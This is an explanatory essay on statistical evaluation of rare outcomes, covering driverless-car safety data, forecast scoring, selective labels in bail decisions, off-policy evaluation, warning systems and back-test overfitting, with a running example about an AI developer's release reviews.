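A driverless-car company did eventually collect enough outcomes to settle some questions, but in 2016 this looked remote. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that developers would have to drive their cars millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a rate no worse than this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). This is the rule of three again: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Paddock said in a statement from her employer, the research organisation RAND, that no developer had logged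 more than about 1.3 million miles (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

By the end of June 2026, cars operated by the driverless-taxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The total had been about 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026). The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts in this table follow from its published percentages and differences, except for deaths:

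| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | 440 | 80 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Deaths alone | about 3, at the national rate | not reported separately | unsettled |

The first three differences are far too large to be chance. Even for serious injuries, with only three crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

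Peer-reviewed studies found the same pattern on fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. At 56.7 million miles, there were enough crashes to compare eleven types separately, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that suspected serious injuries were down by 85% in that study. Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, claims for property damage were 88% lower and claims for bodily injury were 92% lower. Both reductions were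 statistically significant.

Statistical significance deals only with chance. Waymo produces the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data. The human injury benchmark is adjusted upward because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. The serious-injury benchmark is not adjusted, which if anything favours the human drivers. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. It also pools many software versions, so it is a better measure of the service's record to date than of the next release.

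It is still unclear whether Waymo's death rate differs from that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference and does not report deaths separately. Driving 271.3 million miles without a death would put the upper limit on its rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 2016 human benchmark of 1.09. With a single death, the limit would be 1.75. The national rate is also only a rough guide to the streets where Waymo operates, because it includes freeways and country roads. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

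Testing whether driverless cars halve the death rate would take about 2.4 billion miles, nine times Waymo's total, under the same assumptions as the developer's comparison with a known old rate. An evaluator with strong prior evidence could need far fewer. If she were already 90% confident that the cars' death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate, the conservative Bayesian formula would require 76 million miles without a death. The reduction in serious injuries may be good evidence for that belief, but inferring a lower death rate from it depends on how injuries and deaths are related, which the injury count cannot confirm.

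Waymo could reach a verdict on the less severe outcomes because it had hundreds of expected crashes and a very large effect. An AI developer with two severe incidents a year has far fewer events to count, and if the safety team is right about a 50% reduction, the effect is smaller too.

### Scoring only the disasters

Waymo's comparison counts every mile, including the uneventful ones, but after a disaster people often look only at the disaster and ask who predicted it. In 2009 an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce the general problem that a forecaster judged only on disasters does best by always predicting disaster.

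Suppose 1,000 deployments produce ten severe incidents, and two reviewers have given a probability for each deployment. The careful reviewer gave 10% to 50 deployments, five of which caused incidents, and 0.5% to the other 950, which caused the other five. The alarmist gave every deployment 90%. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| | All 1,000 deployments | Only the ten with incidents |
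|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Alarmist | 0.80 | 0.01 |

An inquiry that examined only the ten incidents would conclude that the alarmist had predicted them, and would miss the 990 false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, since they won't be penalized for false alarms.

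Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance, while an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecast. The first forecaster's average error over all outcomes was 0.64, compared with 2.51 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the smaller error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. The reversal does not occur when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then gets the extreme cases right too.

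An evaluator can avoid the problem by grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Of the deployments to which the alarmist gave a 90% chance of an incident, 1% caused one.

Another remedy applies when forecasters give a whole range of possible outcomes, such as the size of a loss. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, takes the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most *z*" and adds it up over every value of *z*. To emphasise extremes, an evaluator can add up only the values above a high threshold *r*:

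∫ᵣ^∞ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. Every case still receives a score, so a forecaster who predicts an extreme outcome on an ordinary day gets a worse score for it. In the simulation, this score restored the right order, with 0.018 for the best forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. But emphasizing extremes did not make up for having few of them. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could identify the better of two forecasts, an ordinary logarithmic score over all outcomes generally did at least as well as the weighted scores.

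### Differences in the far tail

Even a score that covers every case can fail to reveal the most important errors. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 million on 999 days in 1,000. On the remaining day, which nobody can identify in advance, the standard deviation is $10 million. A loss of more than $10 million then occurs about once in 25 years. One forecaster knows all this, while another has never noticed the bad days and considers such a loss practically impossible. The first forecaster's CRPS, measured here in dollars, averages about $571,000, and the second's is worse by only $1.81 on average.

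The gap is so small because the expected penalty depends on the square of the difference between the two forecasts. They differ by one in 1,000, so the penalty is one in a million. A logarithmic score would penalize the second forecaster much more heavily on a day with a huge loss, but the evaluator would have to wait for such a day.

In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that changing the score cannot remove the problem. They consider measures such as the *extreme value index*, which describes how quickly the probabilities of larger and larger losses shrink. A blend of a thin-tailed distribution and a tiny share of a heavy-tailed one has the index of the heavy-tailed one, since sufficiently large losses come almost entirely from that share. As the share shrinks towards zero, the expected score changes gradually, but the index stays the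 same until the share reaches zero, when it drops. So no score can have its best expected value exactly when the forecaster reports the correct index. Asking for the whole distribution does not help either, because under any proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does), two forecasts can have almost the same expected score and very different tails.

The result applies to losses larger than any on record. To judge a forecast of those losses, an evaluator has to assume something about the shape of the tail or use simulated events. The result does not apply to a fixed percentile such as the 99% VaR, which evaluators can score and which a bank's losses exceed two or three times a year.

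## What would have happened if the process had decided otherwise?

A judge finds out whether a defendant would flee before trial only by releasing him. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label". Adding more old cases doesn't help, because they also lack outcomes for the defendants who were jailed.

The AI developer in the running example has the same problem if it back-tests its new rules on last year's requests. Suppose the old rules cleared 200 of 250 proposed deployments, and two of the 200 caused severe incidents. The new rules would have blocked 30 of those 200, including one of the two that caused incidents, and cleared 20 of the 50 that the old rules blocked, for a total of 190 clearances. The developer knows that 170 of these produced one incident, but the other 20 never ran. If all 20 would have been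 harmless, the new rules have an incident rate of 0.53%, and the safety team's claim looks right. If one of them would have caused an incident, the rate is 1.05%, which is no better than the old rules' 1%.

Lenders face the same gap with the loans they refuse. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that this gap may also distort decisions. Decision-makers may become too harsh because bad loans and missed court dates are visible, while nobody can identify the refused borrowers who would have repaid.

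### Judges and an algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. They used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about three-quarters of them. The researchers trained the algorithm on some of the released defendants to predict who would miss court, and tested it on other released defendants.

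Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again. The algorithm had therefore identified people who really were high-risk. This finding requires no guess about what detained defendants would have done, because it uses only the outcomes of those who were released.

It is much harder to show that the algorithm's decisions would have been better overall, because it would also have released some people whom the judges jailed. An evaluator could assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but judges also see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If judges use such signs well, the jailed defendants were riskier than the released defendants with similar records, and the evaluator would overestimate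 how well the algorithm would have done.

Lakkaraju and colleagues got round this with a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges get 1,000 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the evaluator removes the riskiest 200 to leave 700, the number the strict judge released. If 80 of those 200 had missed court, 55 of the remaining 700 did, compared with 84 for the strict judge. The records show whether each of the 900 missed court, and a defendant in jail cannot miss court, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes.

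Kleinberg and colleagues found that when New York's stricter judges jailed more defendants, they seemed to choose them from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than starting with the riskiest. If these judges had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime (here mainly missed court dates) while jailing only 48.2% as many additional defendants. Alternatively, they could have jailed as many as they did and achieved a 75.8% larger reduction.

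Contraction works only if the lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. If a judge appears lenient because the court sends him minor cases, the algorithm will look better than it is. The method also cannot test a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, and the estimate is unreliable if that judge has handled few cases. Finally, the 100 defendants the lenient judge jailed stay jailed in the test, and the algorithm only chooses whom else to jail. If it would have released many of those 100, the result is weak evidence of how it would perform alone.

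To estimate the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions with the algorithm's, the researchers had to infer the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of similar released defendants. In one such simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The effect of full replacement is more useful to know than what contraction measures, but estimating it depends more on the assumption that jailed defendants resemble released ones.

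An organisation that applies a single written rule to every case has no lenient judge to compare with. If it once used a looser threshold, it could use the decisions from that period instead, provided that the cases were similar then. An AI developer would struggle to argue that its cases were similar, since its models change from year to year.

### Reweighting past decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced by one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. It relies on past cases in which the old rule happened to make the decision the new one would have made, but these cases are rarely typical.

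Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form. Doctors gave a drug to 400 of the mild patients, of whom 20 died, and to 100 of the severe patients, of whom 30 died. A new rule would give the drug to every patient. Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 10% died, but that figure underestimates the death rate under the new rule because the doctors gave the drug mostly to mild cases.

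*Importance weighting* corrects for this by giving more weight to cases in which the old process was unlikely to make the choice it made. The estimate is:

*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ *wᵢ* × *yᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *b*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the information about case *i*, *aᵢ* is the action the old process took, and *yᵢ* is the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. The probability of taking that action in such a case was *b* under the old process and is π under the new rule. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. They gave it to 20% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 5. Untreated patients get a weight of zero because the new rule treats everyone. The weighted number of deaths is 1.25 × 20 + 5 × 30 = 175, so the estimated death rate under the new rule is 17.5%.

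The estimate now depends heavily on 100 severe patients who each count five times. Statisticians measure the loss of precision by the *effective sample size*, (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*², which here is 1,000² / 3,125, or 320. Although 500 of the hospital's 1,000 records are for treated patients, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 320 equally weighted patients.

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without the drug, and then average its predictions for the choices that the new rule would make. This avoids large weights but fails if the model is wrong. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches:

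*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ { *m*(*xᵢ*, π) + *wᵢ* × [*yᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*)] }

The first term is the model's prediction under the new rule, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for treated mild patients but predicts 20% for treated severe patients, whose true risk is 30%. Its predictions alone average 12.5%. But 30 of the 100 treated severe patients died, ten more than the model predicted. Each of these extra deaths counts five times, which adds 50 deaths per 1,000 patients and brings the estimate to the correct 17.5%.

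The doubly robust estimate is also correct when the model is right but the weights are wrong. For example, if the evaluator wrongly believed that doctors gave the drug to half of the severe patients, importance weighting alone would give 8.5%. The doubly robust estimate would stay at 17.5%, because a correct model's errors average zero whatever the weights. If the model and the weights are both wrong in these ways, the doubly robust estimate is 14.5%.

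### What the records must contain

*Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) gives two conditions for using such methods. One is that there is no *unobserved confounding*, meaning the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors withheld the drug from severe patients who looked especially frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the treated patients were stronger than their records suggest, and both the weights and the model would be wrong.

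The other condition is *overlap*, which means the old process must have had some chance of making each choice in every kind of case. If doctors never gave the drug to severe patients, there would be no treated severe patients to reweight, and the formula would divide by zero.

Codified processes often satisfy the condition about confounding, because an evaluator can look up what information the code used. But they usually lack overlap. A lender's software that refuses every applicant below a certain score gives those applicants a 0% chance of a loan, so its records contain no information about whether they would repay. Human judgment can provide overlap, since two doctors may treat similar patients differently, but it can fail the condition about confounding because the doctors' reasons may not be in the records.

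Even human decisions can lack overlap. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no defendant of that kind is released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even when the records leave nothing out. It proposes using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gap. This may be sensible when training an algorithm but is risky when evaluating one. If the experts all make the same mistake, an evaluator who treats their agreement as the right answer will count the mistake as a success.

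An organisation can create overlap by making some decisions at random. A lender might approve a random one in 100 of the applicants it would normally refuse, and give each a weight of 100 in later evaluations. It would lose some money on bad loans. An AI developer could hardly release models that had failed its safety checks to observe the outcomes, though it might randomise borderline cases. For other cases, it would need to estimate the missing outcomes another way, such as with a simulator.

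### Rare outcomes make it worse

When the outcome is rare, a few cases can determine the estimate. Hatamyar and Kreif ran simulations in which about 25% of people received a treatment and, in the rare-outcome settings, 2% to 6% had the bad outcome. For a treated person with a 25% chance of treatment and a predicted risk of 4%, the correction term in the doubly robust formula is (1 − 0.04)/0.25, or 3.84, if the bad outcome occurs and −0.16 if it does not. Most such cases therefore contribute a small negative number, and about one in 25 contributes a positive number 24 times as large. With a few hundred treated people, one or two more bad outcomes can noticeably change the result.

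The researchers used these scores to learn simple rules for deciding whom to treat. Rules learned directly from the scores performed worse than rules learned from smoothed estimates of how much the treatment helps people with given characteristics. Smoothing limits the influence of a single death, but it cannot add information missing from the data.

Their real example concerned subsidised health insurance and infant deaths in Indonesia, using births from 2002 to 2014. Insured mothers were more often poor and rural than uninsured mothers, so the researchers adjusted for these and other differences. Depending on the method, the estimated average reduction was three to five infant deaths per 1,000 births, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. For an estimate of five fewer deaths per 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 fewer to five more. The researchers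 could not tell from the data whether insurance saved lives on average, and a rule for targeting it would depend on even smaller differences between groups of families.

### Decisions in sequence

Overlap shrinks quickly when a process makes a series of decisions about the same case. A doctor may adjust a dose every few hours, and an AI monitor may decide at each step whether to let a task continue. The weight for a whole history is then the product of the weights for each step:

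*wᵢ* = Π [π(*aᵢₜ* | *xᵢₜ*) / *b*(*aᵢₜ* | *xᵢₜ*)], multiplied over all steps *t*

Suppose a new rule makes one definite choice at each of ten steps, and the old process had a 70% chance of making the same choice each time. The chance that a history matches throughout is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Out of 1,000 histories, about 28 match and the other 972 get a weight of zero. If the outcome of interest occurs in 1% of cases, the 28 matching histories will contain an average of 0.28 events.

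There is about a 75% chance that none of the matching histories contains the event, which would make the estimated rate zero. If one does, its weight of 35 raises the estimate to 3.5%, so the estimate cannot be close to the true 1%. The evaluator would need about 35,000 histories to expect ten events among those that match. Getting 4,700 matches, the number needed for each side of the running example's comparison, would take about 166,000 histories.

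Evaluators can reduce the problem by estimating what happens after each step separately and then linking the steps. This uses far more of the data. But they have to assume that the recorded state of a case at each step contains everything from its past that affects its future, which is a strong assumption when the case is a hospital patient.

A well-known medical example is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions and recommended one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Using a form of importance weighting, the researchers estimated that its choices were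 better than the doctors'. In a separate set of 79,073 admissions, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones.

The second finding, that mortality was lowest near the recommended doses, could hold even if the recommendations were useless. A patient who received far more vasopressor than the system recommended was probably one whose blood pressure kept falling, and such patients die more often whatever the system recommends. The importance-weighted estimate has the problem that long histories rarely match the system's choices throughout. A full 72-hour record contains 18 choices. If doctors agreed with the system 70% of the time, about 130 of the 79,073 patients would match on all 18. With 50% agreement, there would probably be none.

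Some of the same researchers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019), which tells readers of such studies to ask whether the system had all the information that the doctors used, and how many patients' records bear on the new policy. In another response, Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the treatments that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients were sound. Running such a system silently at the bedside would show how often doctors agree with it and reveal some dangerous recommendations. But it wouldn't show what would have happened if the recommendations had been followed, because the patients would still receive the doctors' doses. To find out whether it saves lives, a hospital would have to let the system's recommendations affect the care of a randomly chosen group of patients.

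### When a warning prevents the event

Warning systems are also hard to test because a successful warning prevents the event that would have shown it was correct. Suppose a hospital tests an alert on 1,000 patients without showing the alerts to staff. The alert fires for 80 of the 100 patients who deteriorate and for 120 others, so it catches 80% of deteriorations, and 40% of its alerts are correct.

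The hospital then turns the alert on, and staff treat the patients it flags. In the next 1,000 similar patients, the alert fires 200 times, as before, but treatment prevents 60 of the 80 deteriorations that would have followed. Only 20 of the 200 alerts now precede a deterioration, so 10% of them appear correct. Another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert, so the system seems to catch only half of the cases. Its measured accuracy has fallen because the treatment worked. If engineers retrained the system on the new data, it would underestimate the risk to patients like the 60 it had helped.

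Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, work out when accuracy on old data is a fair guide to harm prevented. For a system that makes one prediction per patient, the expected number of bad outcomes after it goes live is:

*N* − (1 − ρ) × *TP*

*N* is the number of bad outcomes in the old data, *TP* is the number that the alert would have caught, and ρ is the share of those that would still occur after treatment. In the hospital example, the formula gives 100 − 0.75 × 80, or 40. If the treatment works equally well for everyone, the system that catches more cases also prevents more harm, even when nobody knows ρ. But if it works better for some patients than others, a system that mainly catches patients who are beyond help could prevent less harm than an equally accurate one that catches patients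 who can still respond.

Many hospital systems update their predictions every hour, so timing matters too. Schuler and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated trial in which the "patients" were objects moving along a line. Each started at rest, and a constant force pushed it to the right while a random force pushed it either way. A patient had the bad outcome if it moved more than one unit to the right. The treatment was a single strong push to the left, which came too late if the patient was already moving fast.

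The researchers recorded untreated patients over 20 time steps and fitted a model to predict whether each would suffer the outcome within the next five steps. They used the model to build four alert systems, with risk thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each system fired at most once per patient, when the predicted risk passed its threshold. They first scored the systems on untreated patients, as in an ordinary back-test. Then they ran a trial in which each system controlled the treatment of 1,000 new patients, while another 1,000 received no treatment.

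| Alert threshold | Back-test: alerts with the outcome in the next five steps | Back-test: alerts with the outcome at any later time | Trial: outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 289 of 908 (32%) | 702 of 908 (77%) | 606 |
| 40% | 324 of 435 (74%) | 348 of 435 (80%) | 74 |
| 60% | 96 of 136 (71%) | 98 of 136 (72%) | 0 |
| 80% | 13 of 21 (62%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 27 |

The 40% threshold looks clearly better than the 20% threshold by the five-step measure, because it catches more outcomes with fewer than half as many alerts. In the trial, however, the 20% threshold prevented eight times as many outcomes. The five-step measure counted many of its alerts as false alarms because they came more than five steps before the outcome, but those were the alerts that left enough time to act.

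Counting outcomes at any later time gives an upper limit on how many the system could prevent, since a treatment can at most prevent them all. Schuler and colleagues recommend this measure when only old data are available. In this case it ranked the 20% threshold first, but it greatly overstated the benefit of the 40% threshold, which caught 348 outcomes and prevented only 74. Chance also affects the results. In the trial, the 80% system appears to have prevented 27 outcomes with 24 alerts, which is impossible, but two groups of 1,000 can easily differ by that much through luck.

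The article states that the back-test used 500 patients, which is inconsistent with 908 first alerts. The simulation's designers also assumed that late treatment fails, so their results show that accurate alerts can fail to help patients, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The assumption is partly realistic, because many treatments work better early. The designers' proposed remedy is practical. A hospital can show the alerts to staff for a random half of its patients and record them silently for the rest, so that it can still observe the outcomes the alerts would otherwise prevent.

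### Judging a decision-maker against a critic

Evaluators can sometimes compare decisions with a rival's recommendations. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government that ignores the different policy its opposition recommends, so nobody sees what that policy would have done. Babichenko asks whether an observer who watches for long enough can work out which side is better informed.

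If a government and its opposition each say what they think best, an observer may never find out which of them knows more. Suppose the government repeatedly chooses between a safe option that is worth 2 and a risky one that is worth either 1 or 3. In a third of the periods, both sides prefer the safe option. In another third, both prefer the risky one, and it turns out to be worth 3 in 80% of these. In the remaining third, the government chooses the safe option while the opposition recommends the risky one. This record is consistent with two opposite situations. The opposition may know more, in which case the risky option would have been worth 3 in 80% of the disputed periods. Or the government may know more, in which case the figure would have been 40%. The two situations differ only in periods when the government did not take the risk, so more data of the same kind would not help.

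Babichenko then supposes that both sides know how the observer will judge them and care only about winning. The observer uses a *scoring test*, which gives each period a number based on the decision, the recommendation and the observed outcome. The decision-maker wins if the average is above zero and the adviser wins if it is below, with a fixed rule for ties. Babichenko proves that when the two sides choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed one, however many options there are.

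With two options, the score in each period is the value of the chosen option, made negative if the adviser recommended the other one. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. Suppose one option is worth 4 and the other 1, and a coin toss in each period decides which is which. A decision-maker who knows the result can choose the better option 20% of the time. The average score is then zero whatever the adviser recommends, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1, and an average of zero counts as a win for the decision-maker.

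If only the adviser knows which option is better, a decision-maker who chooses at random matches the adviser's recommendation half of the time. The adviser always recommends the worse option, so mismatches occur when the decision-maker has chosen the better one. The average score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1.5, and the adviser wins. No other strategy gives the decision-maker a better average.

The example also shows that the test can reduce the value of the decisions. The informed decision-maker wins by choosing the better option only 20% of the time, which yields an average value of 1.6 when 4 was available. Babichenko proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable. With two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the value the decision-maker could have achieved, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

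The result is worse when one side sees the other's choice before making its own, as an opposition usually does. No scoring test can then identify the better-informed side in general. There is an exception when one option is safe, with a known value, and the other is risky:

| Who chooses when | Can a scoring test identify the better-informed side? |
|---|---|
| Both at once | Yes |
| One after the other, in general | No |
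| One safe and one risky option, adviser first | Yes |
| One safe and one risky option, decision-maker first | No |

When the adviser goes first and wrongly recommends playing safe, a better-informed decision-maker can expose the bad advice by taking the risk, which produces a visible result that counts against the adviser. When the decision-maker goes first and wrongly plays safe, an adviser who knows better can't prove it, because the observer gives a score of zero whenever the decision-maker plays safe. A release review resembles this case if blocking a model has a known downside and releasing it is the risk. An outside auditor's advice could be exposed as bad by the committee's decision only if the auditor gave it before the committee decided.

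These limits apply to tests that treat every period alike. An observer could instead run the identifying test only occasionally, for example in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the other periods. Babichenko shows that, when both sides choose at once, this identifies the better-informed side with a probability as close to 100% as the observer likes, while the decision-maker achieves almost all of the available value in the long run. It is still unknown whether a more general test could identify the better-informed side when the two sides choose in turn.

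Another solution is to ask both sides to choose an option and also to forecast the result of the one that the decision-maker takes. The observer can then compare their squared errors, which will be smaller in the long run for the better-informed side. For example, an AI developer could ask its release committee and its critics for the probability of a severe incident in each deployment that goes ahead. It could then compare their forecasts without knowing what the blocked deployments would have done.

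The theorems assume that one side knows everything the other knows and something useful besides, that everyone agrees on what a good outcome is, and that the results of one period do not depend on those of another. The guarantee for a limited number of periods can require a very long record. If the better-informed adviser can secure an average score of only −0.1, the proof applies from 160,000 periods onwards, although a shorter record might be enough in practice. Babichenko also assumes that the observer sees each outcome immediately, and expects delays to make the problem harder. With the 18-month delay in the running example, the committee would clear another 300 deployments before a typical incident came to light.

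## What goes wrong when many versions are tried on the same past?

When the AI developer back-tested its new rules, they blocked 30 of the 200 deployments that the old rules had cleared, including one of the two that caused severe incidents. A rule that blocked 30 of the 200 at random would catch at least one of the two incidents 28% of the time. If the safety team had tried ten such random rules, it would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one that caught an incident, and managers who saw only that rule would think it worked.

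When an evaluator tries many versions on the same past data and picks the one that scores best, that score partly reflects luck. This is called *back-test overfitting*, and it can happen even when the evaluator knows every outcome and no information has leaked in from the future.

### The best of many useless rules

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate in finance, where a computer can back-test thousands of versions of a trading strategy in minutes. Investors commonly score a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return divided by the variability of that return:

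*SR* = (μ / σ) × √*q*

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe asset such as a government bond, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and *q* is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 0.04% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.04 × √250, or about 0.63.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, consider strategies with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. The ratio measured over *y* years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. After one year, then, about 16% of useless strategies have a ratio above 1. If a researcher tries *N* independent ones for a year, the best ratio will on average be approximately:

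*E* = (1 − γ) × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))

*Z*⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies, γ is about 0.577, and *e* is about 2.718. For ten worthless strategies, *E* is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57, so the best of them looks excellent.

A longer record reduces the best ratio to *E*/√*y*. Setting this equal to a target ratio *S* and solving for *y* gives the *minimum back-test length*, (*E*/*S*)² years. With a shorter record, the best useless strategy will on average beat the target. For a target of 1, the lengths are:

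| Independent versions tried | Average best ratio after one year | Minimum back-test length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 years |

The limit for five years of data is therefore 45 versions. With 45 versions, the chance that at least one useless strategy shows a ratio above 1 is about 44%, so Bailey and colleagues go too far when they warn that a researcher who tries more is "almost guaranteed" to find one. But 45 is still a generous limit. To keep that chance down to 5%, the researcher could try only four versions on five years of data, or would need about nine years of data for 45.

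The formula assumes that the versions are independent, but they rarely are. In one demonstration, researchers generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of purchase or sale, the holding period, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, for 8,800 combinations in all. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test designed for a single strategy gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero. With 8,800 independent rules, the best ratio would have been nearly 2. But a rule that buys on the eleventh of the month holds the same position most of the time as one that buys on the twelfth, so the search was equivalent to trying roughly 100 independent rules.

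Bailey and colleagues argue that a useless strategy chosen this way will often lose money afterwards, because good spells in markets tend to reverse. Without such reversals, it should earn nothing on average. One of their simulations gives every strategy the same average return over the whole period, so a good first half must be followed by a bad second half. Another assumes that profits drift back towards a long-run level. The losses therefore depend on how the market behaves, but luck and a large number of attempts are enough to inflate a back-test.

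### Splitting the record into blocks

The usual precaution is to develop a strategy on one part of the record and test it on a part held back. This works once, if the researcher knows nothing about the held-back years. But most researchers remember when the markets crashed, and a language model's training data may include accounts of those crashes. If the strategy fails and the researcher tests another on the same held-back years, those years become part of the search. The held-back years may also be unusual.

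Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose using every part of the record for both purposes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the results of every version in every period.
2. Cut the record into an even number of equal blocks.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks.
4. For each choice, find the version that did best on the chosen half, and rank it against the others on the remaining half.
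5. Count how often the winner ranks below the median on the remaining half. That share is the estimated *probability of back-test overfitting*.

Suppose an analyst has tried four trading rules and divides the record into four one-year blocks. For simplicity, the score is total profit, in millions of dollars:

| | Year A | Year B | Year C | Year D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 14 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 9 |
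| Rule 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

On the whole record, the analyst would choose Rule 1. There are six ways to choose two years out of four:

| Years used to choose | Winner and its profit | Profit in the other two years | Rank in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Rule 1: 11 | −2 | 4th |
| A and C | Rule 1: 12 | −3 | 4th |
| A and D | Rule 1: 14 | −5 | 4th |
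| B and C | Rule 2: 5 | −5 | 4th |
| B and D | Rule 3: 4 | 3 | 2nd |
| C and D | Rule 3: 3 | 4 | 2nd |

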